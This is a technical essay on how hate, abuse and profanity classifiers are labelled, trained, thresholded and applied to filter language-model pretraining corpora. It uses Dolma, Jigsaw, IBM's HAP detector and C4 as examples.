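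| Abuse | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| Hate speech | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| All HAP | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The developer reports a recall of 90%, which is correct, while the detector has missed 60 of the 80 hateful sentences. The overall figure is an average of the three recalls, weighted by the share of each category:

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.90

Hate speech has a weight of only 0.08, so it has little effect on overall recall. A detector that missed every hateful sentence would still have an overall recall of 88%, compared with 96% for one that found them all. A developer who compared versions by overall recall might well choose one that was slightly better at detecting swear words but much worse at detecting hate speech.

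The weights are plausible, because hate speech made up about 6% of the hateful and offensive tweets in the Davidson sample. But the mix depends on how researchers collect the text. Hate speech made up a third of the two categories in Malmasi and Zampieri's data, so missing it would have clearly lowered a detector's recall on the combined label. The same detector could therefore have a recall of 90% on one test set and 70% on another without any change in its ability to recognise hate.

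### Dolma's two labels

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) used two labels, "hate" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), to filter the web pages in Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a detector for each label on the same set of comments, released by Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective. Many comments had no tags, and the rest had one or more of six: toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate.

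For the "hate" detector, comments with no tag or only the "obscene" tag were negative examples, and all others were positive. For the "NSFW" detector, all comments tagged "obscene" were positive examples, whatever other tags they had, and the rest were negative.

| Tags on the comment | "Hate" detector | "NSFW" detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | Negative | Negative |
| Obscene only | Negative | Positive |
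| Obscene and insult | Positive | Positive |
| Insult only | Positive | Negative |
| Identity hate only | Positive | Negative |

The name "hate" is misleading because the detector covers abuse in general. For example, a comment that calls another editor an idiot is a positive example, even though it attacks nobody for a protected characteristic. Soldaini and colleagues note that "NSFW" covers toxic comments with sexual or obscene content, not sexual content in general.

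Dolma therefore groups hate with abuse and tries to keep profanity separate, whereas Founta's team grouped abuse with profanity and kept hate separate. A moderator with legal duties about hate speech needs a separate label for hate, as in Founta's scheme. For training data, Dolma's grouping seems more useful in principle, because it separates attacks on people from mere swearing.

In practice, this division may do little to separate profanity from hate. "Obscene" was supposed to be a subtype of "toxic" in Jigsaw's data, so an obscene comment would normally have both tags, which makes it a positive example for the "hate" detector. Fortuna and colleagues examined 159,571 of these comments and found only 317 tagged "obscene" but not "toxic". If the Dolma team applied their rule literally to the same comments, at most 317 could have counted as "obscene only". The detector would then have seen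 very few obscene comments as negative examples and many more as positive ones. It could easily have learned to treat obscene words as a sign of hate, which the rule was presumably meant to prevent.

The two labels also lead to the same result, since the team removed any sentence that scored above the threshold on either one. But with two scores, another developer could apply only one detector or set a different threshold for each, which IBM's single score does not allow.

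### Separate labels, one decision

A detector can score hate, abuse and profanity separately and combine the scores only when deciding whether to filter a text. For example, it might flag a sentence if its hate score is at least 0.3, its abuse score at least 0.5 or its profanity score at least 0.9. Customers who want a yes or no answer still get one. A children's education company could lower the profanity threshold, and a publisher of crime novels could ignore profanity, without retraining the model. The developer can also report recall for each category.

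Separate labels for hate, abuse and profanity only work if a sentence can have more than one. The Davidson data gives each tweet only one of three labels, so a hateful tweet full of swear words is labeled only as hate speech. If a profanity detector were trained on those labels, the tweet would count as an example without profanity. Jigsaw's tags avoid this problem because a comment can have several.

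The compromise has drawbacks. Annotators have to make three judgements about each sentence instead of one, and they agree least about hate speech. The developer needs enough hateful sentences both to train the model and to choose a threshold. Three labels also give the filter more ways to flag a harmless sentence. If each label flags 2% of harmless sentences, the combined filter flags between 2% and 6% of them, depending on how much the labels' mistakes overlap. Some guard models reduce the annotation work because they accept a written list of categories along with the text, but Hartmann and colleagues warn that this leaves the definitions to whoever writes the list.

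Developers may also create separate labels that go unused. Perspective offered six scores, but Hartmann and colleagues found that later work generally kept only the toxicity score and converted it to a yes-or-no label with an improvised threshold. In their position paper, they recommend several instruments, each for a specific concept, instead of another general toxicity tool, but they do not test such instruments. Their paper suggests that separate scores will make little difference if one of them is an all-purpose score that people can use without considering the others.

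Only two of the five premises, the difficulty of annotation and the rarity of hate speech, support using a single label during training, and the argument from rarity is untested. The others support at most a single filtering decision. Separate labels therefore seem a better default for training data, since a developer may want to remove hate but keep profanity. A single label is easier to defend for a chatbot whose operator would block hate, abuse and profanity anyway.

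Even then, the developer should label the test set by category, which takes far less work than relabelling the training data. With 200 hateful sentences chosen at random from the kind of text the filter will handle, the measured recall for hate would usually be within about seven percentage points of the true figure. That is precise enough to distinguish a detector that finds 90% of hate speech from one that finds 25%.

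## How a sentence classifier is trained

A developer starts with unlabeled text, whether the classifier will use one label or several. People label a sample of the text, and a rule combines their votes into one label per sentence. A training procedure then adjusts a model until its scores fit the labels, and the developer chooses the score above which the filter flags a sentence. Much of what the filter flags depends on the steps before training.

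### Collecting and labelling comments

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) went through all of these steps to find personal attacks on Wikipedia. They started with 63 million comments from talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, too few to learn from, so they added 78,126 comments that users wrote around the time they were blocked for personal attacks. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. Searching by author can find attacks that contain no offensive words, which the word lists used by Davidson's and Founta's teams tend to miss.

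Annotators answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?", which produced the most agreement of the several wordings the researchers tried. At least ten crowd workers judged each comment. Workers first had to pass a ten-question test. The researchers also mixed test questions in with the real ones and removed anyone who got fewer than 70% right, which excluded only about 2% of workers. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Annotators could mark that a comment only reported or quoted an attack, but the researchers did not use that detail, so an editor's complaint that someone had called a colleague an idiot could have ended up as an example of an attack.

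### From ten votes to one label

The label is usually the annotators' majority vote. If seven of ten annotators see an attack, the label is 1, just as it would be if all ten did. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the share of votes as the label, which would be 0.7 in this case. They trained four kinds of simple model both ways, and each did better with the shares, even at predicting the majority's verdict. For the best model, the AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment) rose from 0.959 to 0.966. The gain is small, but the shares require no extra annotation.

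The choice of rule changes what a score means. A model trained on the share of annotators who object to each comment predicts what share of people would object, while a model trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most people would. If six people in ten would clearly object to a comment, the first model should give it about 0.6 and the second a score close to 1. Perspective's explanation of a 0.8 score as "8 out of 10 people" fits only the first kind of model.

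### The Jigsaw datasets

Many filters are based on two collections of comments that Jigsaw released for competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website. The figures below come mainly from the documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

| | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Talk pages of English Wikipedia | About 50 English-language news sites, 2015–2017 |
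| Size | 223,549 comments | 1,999,514 comments |
| Labels | Toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate | The same six, plus sexually explicit |
| Form of the label | Yes or no, by majority | Share of annotators who chose it |
| Toxic comments | 9.6% | 8% |

Some of the six labels apply to far more comments than others. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) counts 21,384 toxic comments in the Wikipedia data, 12,140 obscene ones and 11,304 insults, but only 2,117 with identity hate, 1,962 with severe toxicity and 689 with threats. *A little goes a long way* (2020) found that 1,302 of 1,405 identity hate comments were also labelled "toxic". The positive examples for a classifier trained on the "toxic" label therefore include hate speech, but it makes up at most a tenth of them.

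*Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* also notes that the competition data came without a description of how people annotated it. TensorFlow's documentation cites Wulczyn and colleagues as the source. For *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a related release of over 100,000 comments, several crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic or healthy. The competition's "toxic" label probably came from similar work. It is harder to establish what annotators understood by "obscene" or "identity hate".

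The annotation of Civil Comments is better documented. The comments come from a commenting service that closed in 2017 and made its archive public. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw then had crowd workers rate each comment as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", using Perspective's guidelines. When a comment was a reply, the workers did not see the comment it answered, so they had to judge a reply such as "You would say that" without knowing what "that" referred to.

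*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the comments had only four raters. Researchers usually count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, so two of four raters are enough, and one rater's bad mood can change the label.

Soldaini and colleagues trained both of Dolma's detectors on the Wikipedia comments, and IBM's team used Civil Comments. At least four of the seven public classifiers that Yue compared were also trained on Jigsaw data. If several of these filters flag the same sentence, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were trained partly on the same people's votes. They were also trained on arguments among Wikipedia editors and among newspaper readers, all from 2017 or earlier, and a pretraining corpus contains a lot of text that resembles neither.

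### What the training minimises

Developers first set aside some labelled comments for evaluation. Wulczyn and colleagues used 60% of theirs for training, 20% for comparing versions of the model and 20% for the final test.

A classifier with two classes computes two raw numbers for each sentence, z₀ for "harmless" and z₁ for "offensive". They can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

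p = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

Here p is the score, the probability of the label "offensive". For example, if z₀ is 0 and z₁ is 0.456, p is 1.578 / 2.578, or 0.612. IBM's detector gave that score to "Those people are shamelessly bad indeed".

The training procedure compares the score with the label by computing a loss, which is small when the two are close. The standard choice is cross-entropy, where y is the label and ln is the natural logarithm:

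loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose the classifier gives the sentence about shamelessly bad people a score of 0.612 during training. The loss is −ln 0.612, or 0.49, if the sentence is labeled "offensive" (y = 1), and −ln 0.388, or 0.95, if it is labeled "harmless" (y = 0). The training procedure changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the average loss, then repeats this with other sentences, usually going through the data several times.

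Wrong labels do more damage under this formula than one might expect, because training adjusts the model most where the loss is largest, even when the annotator made the error. For example, IBM's detector gives "Those people are very nice indeed" a score of 0.0003. If an annotator had mistakenly labelled it offensive, the loss would be 8.1, more than sixteen times the loss for the correctly labelled sentence above.

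The formula also explains why majority labels and vote shares affect scores differently. With a majority label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, whereas with a vote share of 0.7, it is lowest when the score is exactly 0.7, so training does not favour scores more certain than the annotators' votes. Majority labels therefore tend to push scores towards the ends of the scale. Soldaini and colleagues, who trained on such labels, found that the scores of web sentences clustered near 0 and 1.

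### Choosing a threshold

Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425 because at that point the number of harmless comments flagged equalled the number of attacks missed. Precision and recall were both 63%. This threshold suited their aim of estimating how common attacks were, since the two kinds of mistake cancel out in the total. It would suit a filter less well, since 37% of the flagged comments were harmless.

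They set the threshold on the random sample, which matters because precision depends on how common attacks are. At a threshold of 0.425, the classifier flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, but harmless comments outnumbered attacks by more than a hundred to one. In the sample from blocked users, 16.9% of comments were attacks. With the same recall and the same share of harmless comments flagged, the classifier's precision there would be 97%. A developer who chose a threshold on data enriched with offensive text would expect almost no false positives, and then find many on ordinary web pages.

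### Three designs

The same labels can train very different models. The cheapest common design is fastText. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, gave every word a vector, which is a list of numbers that the training adjusts. To classify a sentence, the program averages the vectors of its words, and a linear classifier turns the average into the raw numbers for the softmax. Their loss is cross-entropy averaged over N texts:

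−(1/N) Σ yₙ log f(BAxₙ)

In this formula, xₙ lists the words in text n, A is the table of word vectors, B is the linear classifier, f is the softmax, and yₙ is the label.

An average ignores word order, so "vandals hate immigrants" and "immigrants hate vandals" get the same score. Joulin and colleagues partly fixed this by adding vectors for pairs of neighbouring words, which raised accuracy on sentiment datasets by 1 to 4 percentage points. Developers can also add vectors for fragments of words. A misspelling such as "idioot" shares several fragments with "idiot", so it can get a similar score even if it never appeared in training. Wulczyn and colleagues found that models using short sequences of characters did better than models using words, and suspected this was because people spell expletives creatively.

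*Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) shows that any fastText classifier with N classes is equivalent to one in which each word has N numbers. With two classes, only the difference between the two numbers affects the score, so each word adds a fixed amount towards "offensive" or "harmless". In effect, fastText is a blocklist with learned weights. It can give "bad" a small weight and a slur a large one, but the weight of "bad" stays the same whether the sentence is about the weather or immigrants.

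A fine-tuned encoder such as BERT can treat those two uses differently. It also starts with a vector for each token, but then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information from the other tokens into each vector. By the last layer, the vector for "bad" depends on what the word describes in the sentence. The developer takes a model that has already learned to fill gaps in ordinary text, adds a small layer that computes z₀ and z₁, and continues training on labelled sentences.

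Encoders can fail when trained on very few examples. *A little goes a long way* compares several classifiers trained to detect identity hate from a small seed set, and BERT had the lowest recall, at 6%.

A large language model can instead classify text using a written definition. *GraniteGuardian*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes this approach with one of IBM's guard models. The developer writes a criterion such as "text contains harm", and the model outputs "yes" if the text meets it and "no" otherwise. Software can use the probability of "yes" as a score. The developer can change the definition without collecting new labels, which isn't possible with fastText or an encoder.

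The drawback of guard models is their size. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares its models with eight open guard models that have between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters, roughly 16 to 700 times as many as IBM's small detector. The 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard had a higher average F1 than all eight, so a bigger model is not always better. But size can help within one model family. In tests of general harm detection reported in *Granite Guardian* (2024), the 2-billion-parameter version had a precision of 61% and the 8-billion-parameter version had 78%, with nearly the same recall.

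A model may also apply a definition differently from the people who wrote it. Yue gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the same question and definitions that the Civil Comments raters had used. Haiku labelled 22% of the comments toxic, while the raters labelled 7.6% toxic. Much of the difference came from the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these comments, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". So a developer who skips the labelled training set still needs labelled examples to find out how the model classifies text.

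### IBM's small detector

IBM's English detector is an encoder small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Tillmann and colleagues compared it with one built on the standard version of BERT.

| | Standard BERT detector | IBM's small detector |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Hidden size (numbers per token vector) | 768 | 576 |
| Intermediate size (width of the main calculation in each layer) | 3,072 | 768 |
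| One sentence, four-core CPU | 63.7 ms | 9.4 ms |
| One sentence, A100 graphics processor | 9.3 ms | 3.9 ms |
| 50 files of book text, eight graphics processors | 1,958 s | 574 s |

The detector is 6.8 times as fast on the CPU but only 3.4 times as fast on the 50 files. The second figure is more useful to a developer filtering a corpus on a cluster of graphics processors.

The CPU gain is surprisingly large for a model with about a third as many parameters as a standard encoder. The dimensions in the table explain why. About three quarters of the small model's 38 million parameters should be in its vocabulary table, where the program only looks up one row per token. The four layers, which do nearly all the calculation, have about 9 million parameters in total, compared with about 85 million in BERT's twelve layers.

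The detector is still slow compared with fastText. At 9.4 milliseconds per sentence, it would take 78 minutes to classify half a million sentences, and the BERT detector would take almost nine hours. Joulin and colleagues used fastText to classify half a million short texts in less than a minute, although on different hardware and a different task. This speed helps explain why the Dolma team, which had trillions of tokens to check, chose fastText.

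IBM built the small model by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Suppose the training text is "The soup was very ___" and the missing word is "hot". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "hot" was right. A teacher might give "hot" a probability of 0.4, "good" 0.3 and "salty" 0.1, from which the student can learn that all three words suit soup. The loss can be cross-entropy again, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. A student can also imitate the teacher's internal calculations. *MUTED* (Tillmann, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's multilingual version of the detector, for which the student learned to reproduce the relations between tokens in the teacher's self-attention.

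The English student first learned general language from a teacher similar to RoBERTa. IBM then fine-tuned it on sentences labelled for hate, abuse and profanity. Hettinga, in *A toxic language filter built for speed*, gives the impression that IBM compressed its larger, 125-million-parameter detector, but IBM's developer guide, *HAP Detection*, also says that the small detector started from a distilled base model. A student that imitates a model like RoBERTa may pick up associations such as the one between Persian people and "stupid" before fine-tuning. Tillmann and colleagues do not test for this.

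IBM released both detectors in September 2024, each with a model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits. The card for the small model says only that IBM trained it on "several benchmark datasets in English", and *Granite-Guardian-HAP-125m* (2024), the card for the larger model, uses the same phrase. The larger model's card reports "superior average performance" on eight toxicity benchmarks and presents the results as charts. Both cards warn of mistakes on text unlike the training data. Without the names of the datasets, a developer can't tell which text differs from the training data, or whether any of the benchmarks overlap with it.

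The *MUTED* paper describes the multilingual detector's training data in more detail. The data contained 1.7 million sentences, most of them English, and included Civil Comments, the tweets collected by Davidson's and Founta's teams, several smaller datasets, and web and news text that IBM had annotated. The English detectors may well have been trained on some of the same sources.

### Languages with little labelled data

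Most labelled data is in English, but IBM has detectors for 11 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Tillmann and colleagues used existing datasets where they could find them and describe three ways to get more.

The quickest labeling method uses a list of toxic words. A program searches hundreds of millions of web sentences for exact matches, and no human reads them. Sentences with a listed word become positive examples and the rest become negative examples. IBM takes about the same number of each. The invented sentences below show the labels this method produces, assuming that the masked words and "idiot" are on the list.

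| Sentence | Label from the list | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| "This cake is f*cking delicious" | HAP | No |
| "He called her a [slur], so I asked him to leave" | HAP | No |
| "People from that country are born less intelligent" | Non-HAP | Yes |
| "Only an idi0t would vote for you" | Non-HAP | Yes |

The label for the cake is correct by IBM's definition, which includes profanity. But the model gets the same label for praise and for abuse, which doesn't train it to tell them apart. The word list's label for the third sentence is a more serious problem, because it trains the model to treat implicit hate as harmless. If the model gave that sentence a score of 0.6, perhaps because of what it had learned from another dataset, the loss would be 0.92 and training would push the score down.

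A classifier trained this way can still flag sentences that the list misses, because unlisted insults often appear near listed ones and the model can learn to associate them. To make use of this, IBM next trains a multilingual classifier on all its data, including the data from the word lists, and runs it over hundreds of millions of web sentences. It then samples sentences with high scores, and human annotators remove the false positives.

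Annotators see only high-scoring sentences, so this step can correct only false positives. An annotator may well throw out the sentence about the man who was asked to leave, if its score is high enough to reach them. The sentence about people who are "born less intelligent" would probably score too low for any annotator to see it. Checking a random sample of low-scoring sentences would find some like it, but the work is tedious because nearly all of the sample would be harmless.

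The third method is machine translation. For Japanese, IBM translated part of Founta's English dataset and kept the original labels. Humans labeled the original English sentences, so some of the positive examples may contain no listed word. But a translation can turn a slur into a neutral word while the label stays the same. Translated tweets also target the groups that English speakers attack, so a Japanese detector trained only on them would learn little about prejudices specific to Japan.

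### Heatmaps and reasons

To help developers understand why a filter flagged a sentence, IBM uses a heatmap that colours each word by its attention weight. In each layer of the classifier, self-attention gives every token a set of weights over all the tokens in the sentence, and the weights add up to 1. The classifier bases its decision on a special marker at the start of the sentence, so IBM takes the marker's weights in the last layer and averages them over the layer's 12 "heads", which are parallel copies of the self-attention mechanism. If a word consists of several tokens, the *MUTED* system uses the highest weight among them. In "Those people are shamelessly bad indeed", the highest weight is on "shame", the first part of "shamelessly".

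Tillmann and colleagues conclude that the highlighted tokens are the ones that "contribute the most" to the classification. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- By the last layer, three earlier layers have already mixed information between the tokens. The vector at the position of "shame" may say as much about "people" or "bad" as about shame.
- A weight has no direction. It cannot show whether a word raised the score or lowered it, and Tillmann and colleagues themselves note that the map highlights important tokens in harmless sentences too.
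- The weights always add up to 1, so some word has the highest weight even if no single word mattered.

The *MUTED* paper tests the heatmaps by comparing them with words that human annotators marked as toxic. The heatmaps had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.08 for random guessing and 0.23 for the best version of HateBERT, an encoder trained on abusive posts. F1 was only 0.32 for finding the target of an insult, such as "those people" in "Those people are horrible drivers". The test measures whether the heatmaps agree with people about which words are offensive, but a classifier could reach its decision in some other way and still have a heatmap that people find sensible.

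Changing a word and scoring the sentence again is a more direct test of whether the word matters. One of IBM's example sentences scores 0.36 with "very" in front of "bad" and 0.61 with "shamelessly" in its place. This is better evidence than a heatmap that "shamelessly" affects the score, though only for this sentence. Yue changed words in thousands of comments in the same way to test whether "you" caused Haiku's mistakes. Rescoring is also faster than computing the attention map. On one processor core, IBM's multilingual detector takes about 0.02 seconds to produce a new score, while the map takes 0.22 seconds.

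## From sentence scores to a filtered training set

Classifiers score sentences, but a training set consists of documents, such as web pages, books and forum posts. The developer therefore needs a rule for documents in which only some sentences reach the threshold. Two developers with the same classifier and threshold can end up with very different training sets if their rules differ.

### Four rules for a document

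A developer has four main options:

- Drop the whole document if the classifier flags any sentence in it.
- Drop the whole document if the classifier flags a set share of its sentences.
- Delete the flagged sentences and keep the rest.
- Keep all the text and mark the flagged parts.

Dropping a document over a single flag sounds cautious, but it removes a lot of harmless text. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences and makes each mistake independently. A harmless document of 50 sentences survives only if the classifier gets all 50 right, so the chance of losing it is:

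1 − 0.99^50 = 0.395, or 39.5%

The risk of dropping a harmless document grows with its length, from 9.6% for 10 sentences to 99.3% for 500, so the rule would drop almost every book. A more accurate classifier helps, but perhaps not enough. The classifier that Wulczyn and colleagues built for Wikipedia flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. At that error rate per sentence, the rule would still drop 16% of harmless 50-sentence documents.

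IBM's rule, which depends on the share of flagged sentences, avoids most of these losses. Tillmann and colleagues don't say what share is too much. If the threshold were 10%, a 50-sentence document would need five flags to reach it. With a 1% error rate, about one harmless document in 7,000 would get that many.

This estimate is too optimistic because a classifier's mistakes are not fully independent. If it misclassifies one sentence in a dialect, it will probably misclassify others by the same writer. If it wrongly flags 10% of a writer's sentences, the 10% rule would drop 57% of that writer's harmless 50-sentence documents.

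The share of flagged sentences is also a poor measure of how harmful a document is. For example, a 40-sentence interview that quotes one swear word in each of six sentences could have a higher share than a polite racist essay of the same length in which the classifier flags only one sentence.

| Rule | Interview (6 of 40 sentences flagged) | Racist essay (1 of 40 flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop on any flag | Drops it | Drops it |
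| Drop at 10% flagged | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Delete flagged sentences | Keeps 34 sentences | Keeps 39 sentences |
| Mark flagged sentences | Keeps all 40, marks 6 | Keeps all 40, marks 1 |

None of the four rules keeps the interview and removes the essay. Changing the percentage would not help, because the interview has more flags than the essay. Only a classifier that recognised the essay's polite sentences as hateful could fix this. Deleting flagged sentences arguably handles the essay worst, because it removes the one rude line and leaves the rest.

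The outcome also depends on how the text is divided into documents. Suppose a forum thread has 100 one-sentence comments and the classifier flags eight. If the whole thread counts as one document, 8% of it is flagged and the 10% rule keeps everything. If each comment is a separate document, the rule drops the eight and keeps the other 92. Soldaini and colleagues compared these formats for the Reddit part of Dolma and chose separate comments because small test models trained on them did better on benchmarks, not for any reason related to abuse.

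### Deleting or marking the flagged text

For Dolma's web pages, Soldaini and colleagues deleted only the flagged sentences, using a threshold of 0.4 for both detectors. They had also tried a much stricter threshold of 0.0004.

The higher threshold removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and the lower one between 29.1% and 34.9%. The lower threshold generally produced better test models, but Soldaini and colleagues needed two to three trillion tokens and could not discard that much text. Their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates mostly removed different text, so the losses added up. They chose the threshold of 0.4 as a compromise to keep enough text, so their choice is not evidence that 0.4 is the right place to separate toxic from harmless sentences. They planned to start with more web pages next time and use stricter thresholds.

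Deleting sentences can damage the text that remains. For example, a passage might read, "A man on the bus called her a [slur]. Two passengers told him to apologise. He got off at the next stop." If the filter deletes the first sentence, the passengers demand an apology for no apparent reason. Counterspeech likewise loses its context when a filter removes the quoted insult and leaves the reply.

Dolma's treatment of personal information suggests a compromise. If a web page contained up to five email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, the team replaced each with a placeholder, and if it contained more, they removed the whole page. A developer could similarly mask a few swear words in an interview and drop pages that are full of them. This would not help with the racist essay, which has almost no offensive words to mask.

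Developers can mark toxic text instead of removing it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites earlier work that added control tokens for toxicity, which are special markers in the training text that the model can learn to associate with different kinds of text. The developer can then start each new reply with the marker for harmless text. A false positive does little damage, because the document stays in the corpus. However, the model still learns to produce toxic text, and anyone who runs the model themselves can change the marker.

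### Filtering single tokens

Developers can also filter units smaller than a sentence. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, partly because models can learn from very short passages. For example, GPT-2's developers found that it had picked up basic French, though its training documents were in English and only some contained a few words of French.

Rathi and Radford did not study hate speech. They wanted models that knew little about medicine but still understood biology, and they trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, and they tried two ways of filtering the medical ones:

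- In loss masking, the model still reads the medical token as context, but the training procedure does not reward it for predicting that token.
- In removal, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

They compared this with dropping whole documents, using models with 521 million parameters and filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently did less damage to the models' ability in biology. The gap was much larger for the biggest models. After token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

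It is unclear how much of this would carry over to hate speech. Many medical tokens, such as drug names, show the topic by themselves, but no single word is offensive in "People from that country are born less intelligent". A classifier that uses context might label every token in that sentence, but then it would remove the same text as a sentence filter. Token filtering seems better suited to profanity and slurs. Loss masking looks especially promising for quoted slurs, since a model could learn to predict the condemnation that follows a slur without learning to produce the slur. Nobody has shown that this works, so a developer would need to test it first.

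### What a sentence loses when it is scored alone

A classifier that scores one sentence at a time cannot use the rest of the document, even if its scores are then used to filter whole documents. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a sentence's meaning depends on who is speaking, whom they are speaking about, the community's norms and the rest of the conversation. The invented examples below show how each kind of missing context can change the correct label.

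| Missing context | The sentence alone | What the document shows |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | "I would never let one of them into my shop." | The villain of a novel is speaking. |
| Target | "They breed fast and carry disease, so kill them on sight." | The page is about rats in a grain store. |
| Quotation | "Women have no place in a laboratory." | A historian is quoting a Victorian professor in order to refute him. |
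| Surrounding sentences | "You can guess which families didn't pay." | The previous paragraph says that the families are Roma. |

In the first three examples, the context makes the sentence less objectionable, so a classifier that doesn't see it may produce a false positive. In the last example, the sentence looks harmless until the reader knows which families it refers to. Adding context would therefore make a filter more lenient on some sentences and stricter on others.

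One solution is to give the classifier a longer piece of text, but some tools score only part of it. Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each input, or roughly 80 words, and Hartmann and colleagues report that its published documentation did not mention this. The score for a 5,000-character web page therefore reflected only the first tenth, and any abuse further down had no effect on it. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data. The limit would have made a large difference to any teams that submitted whole pages, but little to those that submitted one sentence at a time.

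Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, avoided the problem when they tested Perspective on web pages. They split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. This covers the whole page, but it has the same weakness as dropping a document over a single flag, because one mistakenly high score determines the result, and longer pages have more pieces that could be scored wrongly.

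Mendu and colleagues also trained a classifier, HarmFormer, to read longer passages. Its F1 rose only from 0.83 to 0.85 when they doubled the maximum length from 512 to 1,024 tokens, so more text alone may not help much. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to accept the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input, and to report when any of these are missing. They acknowledge that this would require holding more personal data. Many pages in a web corpus also give no clue about who wrote them, so a filter often could not be given the speaker.

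### Harmful text and text about harm

A newspaper report about a racist attack shares a lot of vocabulary with racist propaganda. To separate the two, Mendu and colleagues sorted web pages into three classes instead of the usual two. "Toxic" pages promote harm, "topical" pages discuss it without promoting it, and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. In the hate and violence category, for example, a history of riots in the United States is topical, while a page promoting racial hatred is toxic. They recommend that developers remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

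They wrote a detailed prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni and used the model to label three million pages from the web corpora C4 and FineWeb and from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most such corpora come. Toxic pages made up between 2.1% and 4.1% of the web corpora, and topical pages between 3.4% and 10.6%. A filter that could not distinguish the two might therefore remove more text about harm than harmful text. These figures cover much more than hate speech because the researchers also counted pornography, self-harm, crime and misinformation.

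The distinction was hardest to draw for hate. On a test set of 491 pages labelled by two experts, the prompt had a precision of 73% and a recall of 61% for toxic pages about hate and violence, compared with 89% and 87% for sexual content. Only 43 of the test pages were toxic in the hate category, so the figures for hate are rough. Mendu and colleagues attribute the poor result to pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. Most of the false positives from HarmFormer, which was trained on the prompt's labels, were the same kind of page. These classifiers often mistook quotation for endorsement even though they had the whole article and a written definition to go by.

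Losing such pages could harm a model, because many of them are well written. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) used classifiers to sort more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl by topic, quality and toxicity. "Sensitive subjects", such as war and protests, had the third-highest share of high-quality documents of any topic, and most documents on these subjects were news articles. The researchers think this explains why earlier toxicity filters had made models less accurate. Their figures fit that explanation but do not prove it, since a filter also changes the training data in other ways.

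### What developers have done

The best-known document rule is the one used to build C4. Google's team removed every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", a blocklist from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. This is the strictest of the four rules, applied with a word list instead of a classifier. It took no account of how often a word appeared, who used it or why, so it removed long articles that quoted one obscene word along with the pornographic sites that the list was presumably meant to catch.

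Stranisci and Hardmeier note that C4 was released in both filtered and unfiltered versions, so other researchers could study what the filter had removed. A developer who reuses a corpus also inherits its earlier filtering. For example, Soldaini and colleagues included C4 in Dolma, so that part of Dolma had already been through C4's blocklist before their own classifiers scored it.

To find out what other developers did, Stranisci and Hardmeier read technical reports for models from six public leaderboards, along with papers those reports cited. They searched the 55 documents for words such as "filter", "toxic", "bias" and "hate", and sorted the methods into eight strategies.

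| Strategy | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Select pages by a sign of approval, such as votes for a link on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble trusted text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a classifier flags | Dolma, Qwen |
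| Rule-based | Remove text that matches a word list or another simple rule | C4, Falcon |
| URL blacklist | Exclude listed websites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Have people choose sources or label text | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

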